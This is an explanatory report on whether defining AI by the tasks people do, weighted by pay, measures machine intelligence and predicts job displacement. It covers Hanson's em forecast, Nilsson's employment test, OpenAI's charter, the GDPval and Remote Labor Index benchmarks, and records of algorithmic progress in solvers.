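# Defining AI by the tasks people do: whether it measures machine intelligence, and whether slow progress keeps people in their roles

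## What "AI" has meant, and what is in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a field of computer research, and the name also covers the software it produces. Researchers have usually described their aim as making machines do tasks that previously only people could do. In this report, the "task definition" of AI is the view that AI is this effort.

Critics say that this definition leaves out most gains in algorithms and hardware, since a program can run a thousand times faster than its predecessor without taking over any new task from people. Defenders rely on the economist Robin Hanson, who used the definition in a forecast about jobs. On their reading, any software that takes over a person's role counts as AI, so people stay in their roles as long as AI progress is slow. Much of this dispute depends on what "AI" means, and people have used the word for several different things.

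### How people became the yardstick

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). In August 1955, the mathematician John McCarthy and three others proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. They started from the conjecture that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

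Only one item on that list mentions people. Later topics in the proposal include networks of artificial neurons and a way to measure the complexity of a calculation, neither of which requires comparison with a human. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites the proposal in connection with the field's goal of human-level intelligence. The four proposers shared that ambition but did not tie the whole subject to it. The proposal comes closest to the task definition in a biographical note at the end on Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, who had worked on getting machines to do "tasks which previously could be done only by people".

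By 1971, textbooks were defining AI by comparison with people. Rapaport's *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* lists two such definitions from that year. Nils Nilsson wrote of machines that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", and James Slagle of machines whose behaviour we would call intelligent if we saw it in a human being. Also in 1971, Donald Michie passed on a suggestion that AI is a collective name for the problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. Under that definition, as Rapaport notes, a problem stops being AI once somebody solves it. A programmer on Rapaport's list complained in 1994 that windows, menus and the mouse had once passed for an AI technique.

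Computer scientist Elaine Rich built that moving boundary into her definition of AI as the study of how to get computers to do things at which, "at the moment, people are better". In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) quotes her and objects that the definition takes people as the standard and depends on the date. Both objections are correct, and Rich acknowledges the second with the words "at the moment".

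Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, gave his version in the essay *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016). He described AI as a field whose researchers try to teach computers "tasks that previously only humans could do". This resembles Rich's definition, but the tense differs. Rich's wording covers only the tasks researchers have left to work on, so chess drops out once machines play it better than people. Hanson's wording keeps chess as something AI has achieved, because only people could once play it. His definition therefore allows a running tally of tasks that have passed from people to machines, which is needed to measure progress.

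Bender (2026) asks whether a system is AI once it can do something that only people could do, or only when it can do anything that people can. She also asks what belongs on the list of things people can do. She thinks definitions based on likeness to humans tend to fail, and declines to give one. Her second question matters more for the tally than her first, because the tally needs no threshold but somebody has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. Hanson weights each task by what people pay to get it done.

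Some researchers dropped the comparison with people. In a 1974 review that Rapaport includes, McCarthy wanted the field to study problem solving "independently of its realization in animals or humans". In the 2003 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined AI as the study of agents that perceive their environment and act on it. Others have since built formal measures of intelligence that don't use a list of human tasks.

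### A field, a property and a process

These definitions describe different kinds of things. In Hanson's and Rich's sentences, "AI" means a research field. It can also mean a property that a program has or lacks, or an economic process in which machines take over work that people did. This report calls that process displacement, meaning that people lose a task or role to machines, whether or not the machines do it as people did.

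The economic sense has become more common as the AI industry has grown. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such definitions reduce scientific and social questions to economic metrics. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a 2026 book on the AI industry, deliberately takes an economic approach. It argues that the term "artificial general intelligence" emphasises thinking like a human, and replaces it with the idea of a machine that produces labour.

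A route-planning program shows how the three senses differ. Suppose it chooses the order of a delivery van's stops and the roads between them.

It easily qualifies as a product of AI research, because searching through possible paths for a good one was a standard topic in the field by the early 1970s.

Whether the planner is intelligent depends on the definition. It follows a fixed procedure over a complete map and does not learn from past deliveries. Pei Wang, whose 2019 definition is on Rapaport's list, takes intelligence to be the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, and by that standard the planner has none. Ng's definition would include the planner. He counts a system as intelligent with respect to one kind of problem if it reliably produces right answers to that kind, and he says it need not be able to learn. The planner fits well into what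 Chollet, in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, calls cognitive automation, in which people put their own abstractions into software that then automates a task people normally do. He places nearly all current AI in this category.

Nobody can tell from a program's code whether it has displaced a worker. If the delivery firm used to pay a dispatcher to draw up the routes and no longer does, the program has displaced her, but nobody loses paid work when a family uses the same program to plan a holiday.

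The firm could also do without the dispatcher, and without clever software, by sending the van round the same streets every day on a printed timetable. AI Impacts' *Automated intelligence is not AI* gives a similar example. Someone making toast once had to hold the bread near a fire, watch it, judge how done it was and adjust. A toaster removes the need to watch and judge by holding the bread at the right distance from a predictable source of heat for a set time, but nobody calls the toaster intelligent. Hanson's wording excludes the toaster because he speaks of teaching computers, but it still includes a simple computer program that removes the need for judgement from an office job.

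Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, instead defines AI as a relationship between people and technology. Any technology counts when it appears to take on some of people's cognitive labour, including the abacus and the alarm clock. She then sorts cases by their effect on the person. A calculator harms a child who has not yet learned to add, but leaves an adult's arithmetic unchanged. This definition is too broad to be much use for measuring progress in computer science, but Guest is right that a technology's effect on people depends on who uses it and for what, which a study of the technology alone will miss.

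### Human niches, conventional AI and brain emulations

Hanson's forecast is about human niches, which are roles in the economy that people fill because they are the best or cheapest option. Cost matters as well as quality, so a machine that does the job worse than people can still take the niche if it costs little enough, and one that does it better may not take it if it is too expensive.

Conventional AI is software that people write or train. Hanson calls it "traditional robots" in the 2016 essay and "UAI" on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

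He contrasts it with brain emulation. To make an emulation, or "em", engineers would scan one person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals according to those features. A good enough model would respond to what it sees and hears very nearly as that person would. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan's interview with him for Scientific American, Hanson describes the idea as porting the software in a human brain to new hardware. The engineers would have to understand how brain cells handle signals, but not how the brain as a whole thinks. While conventional AI picks up human tasks piecemeal, an em would start with all of the original person's skills, including the ability to learn a new job.

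In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that ems (brain emulations) have become cheap and uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what follows. A firm could train one em for a job and then copy it as many times as it needed. The number of ems would climb toward the trillions, and their wages would fall close to the cost of running them. The economy would double in a month or less, compared with about fifteen years today. Most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Ems would be concentrated in a few hot, dense cities and do most of their work in virtual reality. Ordinary humans would lose their jobs and live, mostly in comfort, on investments in the em economy. The era might last a year or two of calendar time. Hanson suggests that it could end when conventional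 AI outperforms ems at nearly every job.

Hanson's scenario requires jobs for ems to take, so he had to distinguish ems from conventional AI. If conventional AI already did most human jobs when the first em appeared, firms would have little reason to copy that em, so he also had to argue about which would arrive first. He thought the three technologies ems require (fast computers, brain scanning and models of brain cells) would probably be ready within about a century. He estimated that conventional AI would take two to four centuries to do almost all jobs, based on informal conversations with AI researchers about progress in their subfields. His book therefore assumes that when ems appear, conventional AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability and people will still do most jobs.

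Scott Alexander attacked that ordering in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He argued that engineers have generally built new technology from scratch before they understood the biological equivalent. They made cars by working out combustion, not by imitating muscle fibres, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. He added that emulation researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with very few neurons, while AI programs were already beating chess grandmasters. He also complained that Hanson had talked to AI researchers but seemed not to have asked any neuroscientists when emulation might arrive. These are good objections to the em scenario, and Hanson's estimate of a century for emulation does look thinly supported. They weaken the claim that slow AI keeps people employed less, because people would have one fewer competitor if ems came late or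 never.

### Two questions

The dispute involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the task definition is a sound measure of machine intelligence. The second is whether slow progress by that measure means that people keep their roles.

The forecast that slow AI progress will keep people in their roles is coherent only if "AI" means the same thing when someone measures its progress and when someone predicts its effect on jobs. Even if a tally of tasks captures everything worth calling machine intelligence, people could lose their niches to something that never appears on the tally, such as the printed timetable. They could also lose them to ems. In *The Age of Em*, conventional AI advances slowly for a century, and people still lose nearly all their jobs. Hanson called ems one of the standard routes to human-level AI in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital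 Economy. If ems count as AI, then AI progress in that story comes almost all at once, by a route that nobody was measuring when they asked researchers about their subfields.

Suppose the critics are right that the tally is a poor measure of machine intelligence. Somebody rewrites the route planner to find the same routes with a thousandth of the computation. The algorithm is much better, but the tally stays the same because the program does no new tasks. The dispatcher's prospects may not change either, if the firm kept her on to telephone customers and talk drivers out of quitting rather than because computing was slow. In that case the tally is still accurate about her job, even though it misses the improvement in the machine. But if only the cost of computing kept the firm from replacing her, the new version could put her out of work with no change in the tally.

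## The case for measuring AI by the tasks people do

People can define AI by tasks without settling what intelligence is. A delivery firm can compare its dispatcher's routes with a program's, and two researchers who disagree about whether the program is intelligent can still agree about whether its routes are as good as hers. The firm can also look up her pay, which shows how much of her living depends on the work, while a score on a logic puzzle has no such connection to anyone's income.

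This interest in livelihoods goes back decades. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, described machines for tasks of reasoning, judgement and perception "that previously could be done only by humans", then immediately asked whether they would cause unemployment. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed a successor to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Suleyman's test would measure what a system can do in the world by its ability to make money. Chollet also defends people as the frame of reference, though his own measure of intelligence works quite differently.

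### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 paper quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Until then, the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably serves as a measure of progress. He took his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). They include paralegals, computer programmers and financial examiners, but also dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides and marriage counsellors. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and his reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

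Nilsson then changed one condition so that machines need only be able to automate a job, whether or not anybody has done so, as *What is AGI?* (2013) notes. That article comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He made the change partly because he thought many of today's jobs would probably disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. The test is now a better measure of what machines can do but a worse measure of displacement, because an employer may keep paying a person for work that a machine could do, and a job can vanish without any machine having learned it.

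MIRI suggests running the test with vocational exams, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It admits that this is a little unfair, because no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, but it expects a general AI to be able to train itself for each one. A worse problem, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis warns about in a chapter for the OECD, is that such tests are meant to distinguish between people and can mislead when a machine takes them. Examiners have no reason to test for an ability that every human candidate has, but a machine may lack it.

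A long list of jobs protects against a mistake that AI researchers have made before, which is to treat success at one impressive task as a sign of general ability. In 1958, Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines very close to ultra-intelligence. Chess programs then overtook the best human players, yet in 2013 MIRI still thought general AI was several decades away. Newell and colleagues had allowed that there might be some trick to chess, a device as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. To pass the employment test, engineers would need a separate trick for each of 1,500 jobs or a machine that can learn jobs, and either would give the people who hold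 those jobs reason to care.

### OpenAI's charter

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter requires machines to do better than people, whereas Nilsson would have accepted adequate work. But it requires this only for "most" valuable work, while Nilsson's full test covers all ordinary jobs. The word "autonomous" rules out a program that only helps a paralegal get through twice as many documents.

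Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat this definition as a case of the "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks scientific or social merit. They have a point about incentives, since a company that sells labour-saving software will naturally like a definition based on the value of labour. But a developer has less control over this measure than over its own benchmark, because it can choose the benchmark's puzzles but not what hospitals pay nurses. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's newer statement of principles puts less weight on AGI than the charter did, so OpenAI itself seems to have become less attached to the idea.

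The charter leaves out how to count "most". One could count jobs, tasks, hours or dollars, and these can give very different answers.

### Counting tasks by what they pay

The pay-weighted task share is the share of all work that machines can do, with each task counted by what is paid for it. Suppose that *p* is the total pay for a task, and that *m* is 1 if machines can do the task as well as a competent person and 0 if they can't. The share is then

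$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where the sums run over all tasks.

Suppose an office pays $100,000 a year for ten tasks. Five are routine, such as filing and copying figures between forms, and cost $4,000 each. The other five, which include negotiating with suppliers and handling complaints, cost $16,000 each. A machine that can do all five routine tasks can do half the tasks but scores only 0.2, because those tasks account for $20,000 of the pay. If it could do the five expensive tasks instead, it would score 0.8.

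Weighting tasks by pay also removes an easy way to inflate the score. Without weights, one could raise it by splitting filing into "filing invoices", "filing receipts" and "filing letters", all of which the machine can do. With weights, the three new tasks share the pay of the old one, so the score stays the same. However, weighting by pay leaves out unpaid work. A machine that could look after a sick relative at home would gain no credit for the care that families give without pay. This is a serious gap if the score is meant to measure machine ability, but a much smaller one if it is meant to measure how far people's wages are exposed to machines.

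The formula also needs a date, because pay changes once machines arrive. ParrotRobot (2025) raised this issue about the charter in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, but ParrotRobot thought it would be odd to say that farm machines now outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot would therefore say AGI had arrived only if machines could still do more than half of the valuable work after the economy had adjusted. Another forum member, robo, preferred today's values, because somebody in 1800 who asked what share of the 2025 economy is mechanised farming would hear a tiny number and wrongly conclude that tractors had never mattered much. Both measures are sensible, but weights from before the machines came show how much of the old work machines have taken over, while weights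 from afterwards show how much machines can do of the work people now earn a living from. Anyone forecasting jobs should state which weights they use.

Hanson uses a similar test, which compares the total people earn for doing tasks with the total paid for robots and other computer-based assistants. In 2016 he concluded that people remained far more valuable, because they received far more in total. He says that in a world dominated by robots, almost all of the money would go to the robots or their owners. His test counts only work that machines already do, so a machine that could replace the dispatcher but hasn't adds nothing to the machines' total.

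The two measures can also differ after a machine has taken the work. Suppose the office hands its five routine tasks to software that costs $1,000 a year. Machines now do work that used to earn 20% of the pay, but the software accounts for only $1,000 of the $81,000 the office now spends, or 1.2%. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that computers likewise have a small share of spending because they do a huge number of tasks very cheaply.

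The great advantage of Hanson's approach is that it can be used to settle a bet. Elon Musk and others were predicting rapid change when Hanson (2014), in *AI Boom Bet Offers*, reasoned that if software were about to take over many jobs, firms would buy far more computer hardware to run it. Computers and electronics made up 1.56% of the US economy in 2012, and he offered odds of 20 to 1 that the figure would not rise above 5% by 2025. He also staked $1,200 against $100 that labour's share of US income, which had fallen from 64% to 58% in a decade, would not drop below 40% by the same date. On 1 January 2025 he added a note that he had won. This is decent evidence against the most dramatic forecasts of 2014, but it doesn't show much more, because Hanson would have won the labour bet even if labour's share had fallen by 18 points, nearly a third.

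### Two tests built from paid work

A list of jobs becomes a test only when somebody turns the work into exercises and decides what counts as doing them well. Two groups did this in October 2025.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's attempt to measure AI by the tasks people do. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages, provided at least 60% of an occupation's tasks are digital. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product the expert made in response, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

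For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a human expert and a model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time. The human graders agreed with each other in only 71% of cases, and the blinding was imperfect because the output of xAI's Grok occasionally included the model's name.

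Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what the models would save an employer, which bears on whether people keep their niches. They assumed that an expert tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if it is not good enough. The expected cost is then

$$C = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where *M* is the cost of running the model, *R* is the cost of the expert's checking, *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and *H* is the cost of doing the task by hand. On average *H* was $361 and *R* was $86. Running the model cost next to nothing. The table shows how many times cheaper each OpenAI model made the work, so a figure below 1 means that using it cost more than leaving it alone.

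| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Times cheaper, no checking | Times cheaper, one try | Times cheaper, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

With one try, GPT-5 cuts the cost from $361 to about $307, a saving of 15%. On these averages, a model has to succeed about 24% of the time before it saves anything, because every failure costs $86 in checking. A rise in the success rate from 0 to 20% would therefore save the employer nothing, even though a tally of tasks would record it. The calculation leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes and the checking that human work needs. Including that checking would make the models look better.

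For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought finished projects from freelancers, most of whom they found through the online marketplace Upwork. Each project included the brief, the input files and what the freelancer delivered. After several rounds of review, they kept 240 projects, including work in game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. These had taken the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5, and their average price was $633.

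Trained evaluators and subject experts then compared each AI agent's work with the freelancer's. An agent succeeded on a project if its version was at least as good and a reasonable client would have accepted it as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 240.

Mazeika and colleagues recorded the price of every project, so they can also report "dollars earned", the total price of the projects that an agent completes. Dividing this by $143,991, the total price of all the projects, gives the pay-weighted task share for their sample. The weighting matters because the average price is more than three times the median of $200, and an agent that completed only the small projects would earn very little. Their "autoflation" measure is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects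 would fall if the client always chose the cheapest acceptable version, human or machine. It gives an agent no credit for work that a person would do for less.

Both tests used systems that were available by October 2025. Developers have released stronger models since, so neither 47.6% nor 2.5% is an estimate of what machines can do in late 2026. The gap between the two figures is still worth explaining, because both tests used paid professional work and compared machines with the people who did it.

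Differences in grading can't explain much of the gap, because both tests required the machine to match a professional. If anything, GDPval's grading was harsh on near misses. When experts looked again at GPT-5's losses, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and they rated only about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic.

The kind of work explains more of the difference in results. Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval uses tasks many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, and that models were already good at these. Their own sample has much more design, animation, audio and video.

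In GDPval the models also did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and steadily worse as tasks got longer. A whole project contains many steps, and one bad step can spoil the product. Suppose a project needs five separate pieces of work, the client will reject it if any one of them is poor, and a model gets each piece right 47.6% of the time. If the successes are independent, the model completes the whole project 0.476⁵ of the time, which is 2.4%. The close match with the best agent's score is a coincidence, since nobody has shown that these projects have five parts or that errors are independent. But the arithmetic shows that a model can be nearly as good as an expert at pieces of work and still almost always fail to deliver a whole project.

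Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* calls the loss between benchmarks and real work a "messiness tax", and suggests that it may cut the length of task a model can handle by a constant factor. If the factor were four, a model that managed eight-hour tasks on a benchmark would manage two-hour tasks at work, and both figures would double at the same rate. The benchmark would then overstate what machines can do today but still give the right speed of progress. The essay offers this as a guess, and describes the field experiments as few and their results as mixed.

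### A job is more than a list of tasks

Even if all of these results are correct, they may not describe anyone's job, because part of an employee's work is finding out what needs to be done. GDPval's requests give a model all the context it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* attributes the gap between rising benchmark scores and still-small economic effects to the use of such tidy tasks. Researchers choose clean tasks with a definite end because they are easy to grade, but most workplaces have few of them.

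Tasks in a job also depend on one another, whereas the pay-weighted share simply adds them up. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the economy as a set of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. When they hold the set of automated tasks fixed in their model of past US growth, productivity grows far more slowly, even though the machines already in use keep improving. Windows on Theory gives a simple version of the arithmetic. If people must still do a fraction *ρ* of the work, and machines do the rest *λ* times as fast as people would, output rises by a factor of

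$$\frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/\lambda}$$

If half the work is automated, even infinitely fast machines can only double output. The person who does the other half becomes the bottleneck, which may make her more valuable to the firm.

Losing the same kind of tasks can have opposite effects on different jobs. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, yet one became easier to enter and less well paid, while the other became harder to enter and better paid. The number of tasks each group lost could not have predicted this, because the effect depends on which tasks are left and how much expertise they need.

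The Remote Labor Index answers part of this objection. An agent has to plan the work, combine its pieces and deliver something a client would accept, so it gets no credit for separate pieces that don't work together. But a freelance project is work that someone has already separated from a job and described well enough for a stranger to do. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief was complete, and they excluded projects that required dealing with other people, which rules out work such as the dispatcher's talking drivers out of quitting.

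GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out learning on the job and dealing with customers. A test that covered these would have to run for longer and involve other people. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of remote work. For example, the machine might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback as it goes. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Because all the work is done through a computer, the test still could not cover jobs on Nilsson's list such as dishwasher and roofer's helper.

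## The objection that most gains in algorithms and hardware go uncounted

Nilsson's employment test, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all start with work that people do for pay, but computers also do much work that people never did. Grace reports in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that computers could factor numbers of around twenty digits into primes in the 1970s, and that the record had reached 222 digits by 2013. No firm had people factoring 200-digit numbers by hand, so this gain added nothing to a count of tasks taken over from people.

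Critics of the task definition think it misses much of the progress in computing. It doesn't count machines doing things no person could do, or continuing to improve at tasks where they passed people long ago. Chess programs, for example, could already beat the best human players by 2006. By 2013 the top program was 256 points better than the 2006 leader on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. With that lead, the newer program should take about 81% of the points in a match between the two. The tally of tasks machines can do didn't change, because it already included chess.

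### How fast algorithms have improved

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less computation by using a better method. It is easiest to see when an old program and a new one run on the same computer.

Grace, then a visiting fellow at MIRI, chose six fields with usable records: Boolean satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Solving a Boolean satisfiability problem means finding out whether true-or-false switches can be set so that every condition holds. Programmers enter their solvers in regular competitions, and Grace compared the fastest times on 189 problems used in two consecutive competitions. After two years the best time had fallen by 35% on average. Times improved by 24% a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% a year on those that had taken less than a second.

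Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one rank a year for three. Faster hardware seemed to explain roughly half of the gain in each game. Across the six fields, Grace put the gains from better algorithms at 50% to 100% of the gains from better hardware. She also warned that the sample probably overstates the gains from algorithms. Her most dramatic figure is a ten-million-fold speed-up from algorithms in simulations of magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, on top of a thousandfold gain from hardware. That figure comes from a report that argued for funding such simulations.

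Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, chose their sample from textbooks to get a more representative picture. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of exact methods for solving the same problem. They counted a new method as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. For example, sorting a million items takes a trillion steps with a method that needs *n*² steps for *n* items, but about 20 million with one that needs *n* log₂ *n*, which is 50,000 times fewer.

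Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because somebody had replaced a method whose steps grew exponentially. Larger problems benefited more:

| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
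| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

An algorithm can be faster in theory but useless in practice because it needs a huge fixed number of steps for each item. Some fast matrix multiplication algorithms have this problem. Sherry and Thompson checked for it in the 65% of algorithm families where they could reconstruct the steps and found it was rare.

These results limit the objection. About half of the algorithms that textbook authors think important have had hardly any software gains that the tally could leave out, though it still leaves out gains from hardware. However, the study covers only exact methods, not approximate ones such as neural networks.

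### The record of linear and integer programming

Critics can make a better case from linear programming, which finds the quantities that minimise a cost subject to linear constraints. Integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, as when a delivery firm decides how many vans to send from each depot. Firms have paid for software to solve these problems since the late 1980s, so researchers can still run some old versions.

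In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the fastest solver available for each problem around 2001 with the fastest around 2020. To measure the effect of hardware, they ran the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern processor, which was about 20 times faster. Better algorithms multiplied the speed by about another 9 for linear programs and 50 for those with whole-number constraints, giving total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000. One problem that had taken more than 32 hours with the old solver and computer took 2.67 seconds with the new ones.

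Other studies give much larger figures. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 integer problems, with hardware held fixed. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that software alone made solvers 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. Hardware added a factor of about 570,000, which would make the combined speedup about 450 billion. The software estimate implies a doubling about every 15 months, compared with every three and a half years for a 50-fold gain over two decades.

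The estimates cover different periods and also differ in how they treat problems that the old software couldn't solve. Koch and colleagues calculated their speed-up factor of 50 without the 149 problems that no old solver could finish in 24 hours. They point out that one could produce any speed-up by including more such problems and raising the old solvers' time limit. Their review of earlier work includes a more robust measure, the share of 1,852 problems that one company's solver could finish within 30,000 seconds on the same hardware. That share rose from 15.0% for the 1991 version to 67.1% for the 2007 version.

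Progress has continued since then. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speed-up since the early 2000s at roughly a thousandfold to a millionfold, and describes growing use of graphics processors, which none of the leading solvers used in 2020. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a similar result for Boolean satisfiability, where modern solvers on old computers solved about as many problems as old solvers on modern computers. Two decades of better software had therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Computers were already far better than people at these calculations before these gains, so none of the gains appear in a count of human tasks.

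### Constraint satisfaction

Hanson's own evidence includes a clear example of a field that had already surpassed human-level ability, meaning the performance of a competent person. From 2012 onward, Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, asked experienced researchers for a fractional-progress estimate, which is how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the past twenty years. Most named a small percentage.

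Two of them gave a different sort of answer about constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values that obey a list of rules, such as making a school timetable in which no teacher is in two rooms at once. In 2013 Boi Faltings told Hanson that the field had passed human ability twenty years earlier and had since moved further ahead. In 2016 Henry Kautz said that the field had been at human level twenty years earlier and was now superhuman.

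Hanson's question has no sensible numerical answer in such a field. If *a* is the field's ability twenty years ago, *b* its ability now and *h* human ability, the fraction covered is

$$f = \frac{b-a}{h-a}$$

When *a* equals *h*, the denominator is zero. When *a* is greater than *h*, the denominator is negative, so further improvement makes the fraction more negative.

One could avoid the formula by taking the median answer. Suppose researchers in four fields say 1%, 5%, 5% and 10%, and a researcher in a fifth says that machines passed people long ago. The median is 5%, and it would still be 5% if the fifth field's software became a thousand times faster, or if that field had covered only 11% of the distance. Statisticians often prefer the median because one extreme answer can't distort it, but here the extreme answer describes real progress.

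A third expert, Francesca Rossi, who works on constraint reasoning, told Hanson in 2015 that her field had covered 10% of the distance and was slowing down. That can't be true of a field that had reached human level by the mid-1990s, so she probably had a broader ability in mind than Faltings and Kautz did. She may have included the work of finding out what the constraints are, which a person drawing up a timetable does by talking to teachers. This is a guess, because Hanson recorded only her number and the slowdown.

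Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers understood it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field around its successes. The rule is sensible, and it keeps constraint satisfaction on the list. But it excludes subjects nobody had thought of back then, and machines may have done something new in those.

Ng observes that a test can't detect differences smaller than its own margin of error, so human judges who make more mistakes than a machine can't reliably verify its performance. A simple program can check a timetable against every rule, so a timetable solver avoids this problem. It would be much harder to tell whether a legal opinion was better than any lawyer's.

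### What a cheap calculation is worth

Weighting tasks by what people pay, as Hanson does, creates another difficulty when machines make a task much cheaper, because the machines' share then depends on which prices are used. Suppose people do 1,000 calculations a year at $10 each and other work worth $10,000, so half of all spending goes on calculation. A machine is then built that does each calculation for a tenth of a cent, and buyers order 1,000,000 calculations a year. They now spend $1,000 on machine calculations and $10,000 on the other work, so the machine's share of spending is about 9%. At the old price, its calculations would be worth $10 million, or 99.9% of the total.

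The 9% figure leaves out the thousandfold increase in calculations. The 99.9% figure is no better, because it counts even the millionth calculation as worth $10 to buyers. They bought only 1,000 at that price, so most of the extra calculations must be worth much less to them.

One can estimate how much less by drawing a demand curve through the two points. If each small percentage fall in price raises demand by three-quarters as large a percentage, the curve fits both, and the most that buyers would have paid for the extra 999,000 calculations is

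$$\int_{1{,}000}^{1{,}000{,}000} 10\left(\frac{q}{1{,}000}\right)^{-4/3} dq = 27{,}000$$

dollars, where *q* is the number of calculations. Adding the first 1,000 at $10 each gives $37,000, or 79% of the new total. A curve of another shape would give another answer. The pay-weighted task share, with weights from before the machine came, would be 50%, which is the right figure for how much of the old work people lost. Each percentage answers a different question, and only the 9% appears in anyone's accounts.

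*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. If buyers' use of AI at that level grows, but more slowly than the price falls, they will spend less on it each year while getting more from it. Hanson's comparison of what people and machines earn would then show machines' earnings falling relative to people's.

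### The AI effect

People tend to stop thinking of something as AI once a machine does it well, which is called the "AI effect". Rich's definition makes this a rule, so integer programming stopped counting as AI as soon as solvers became better at it than people. The field then gets no credit for that success or for any progress on the problem since.

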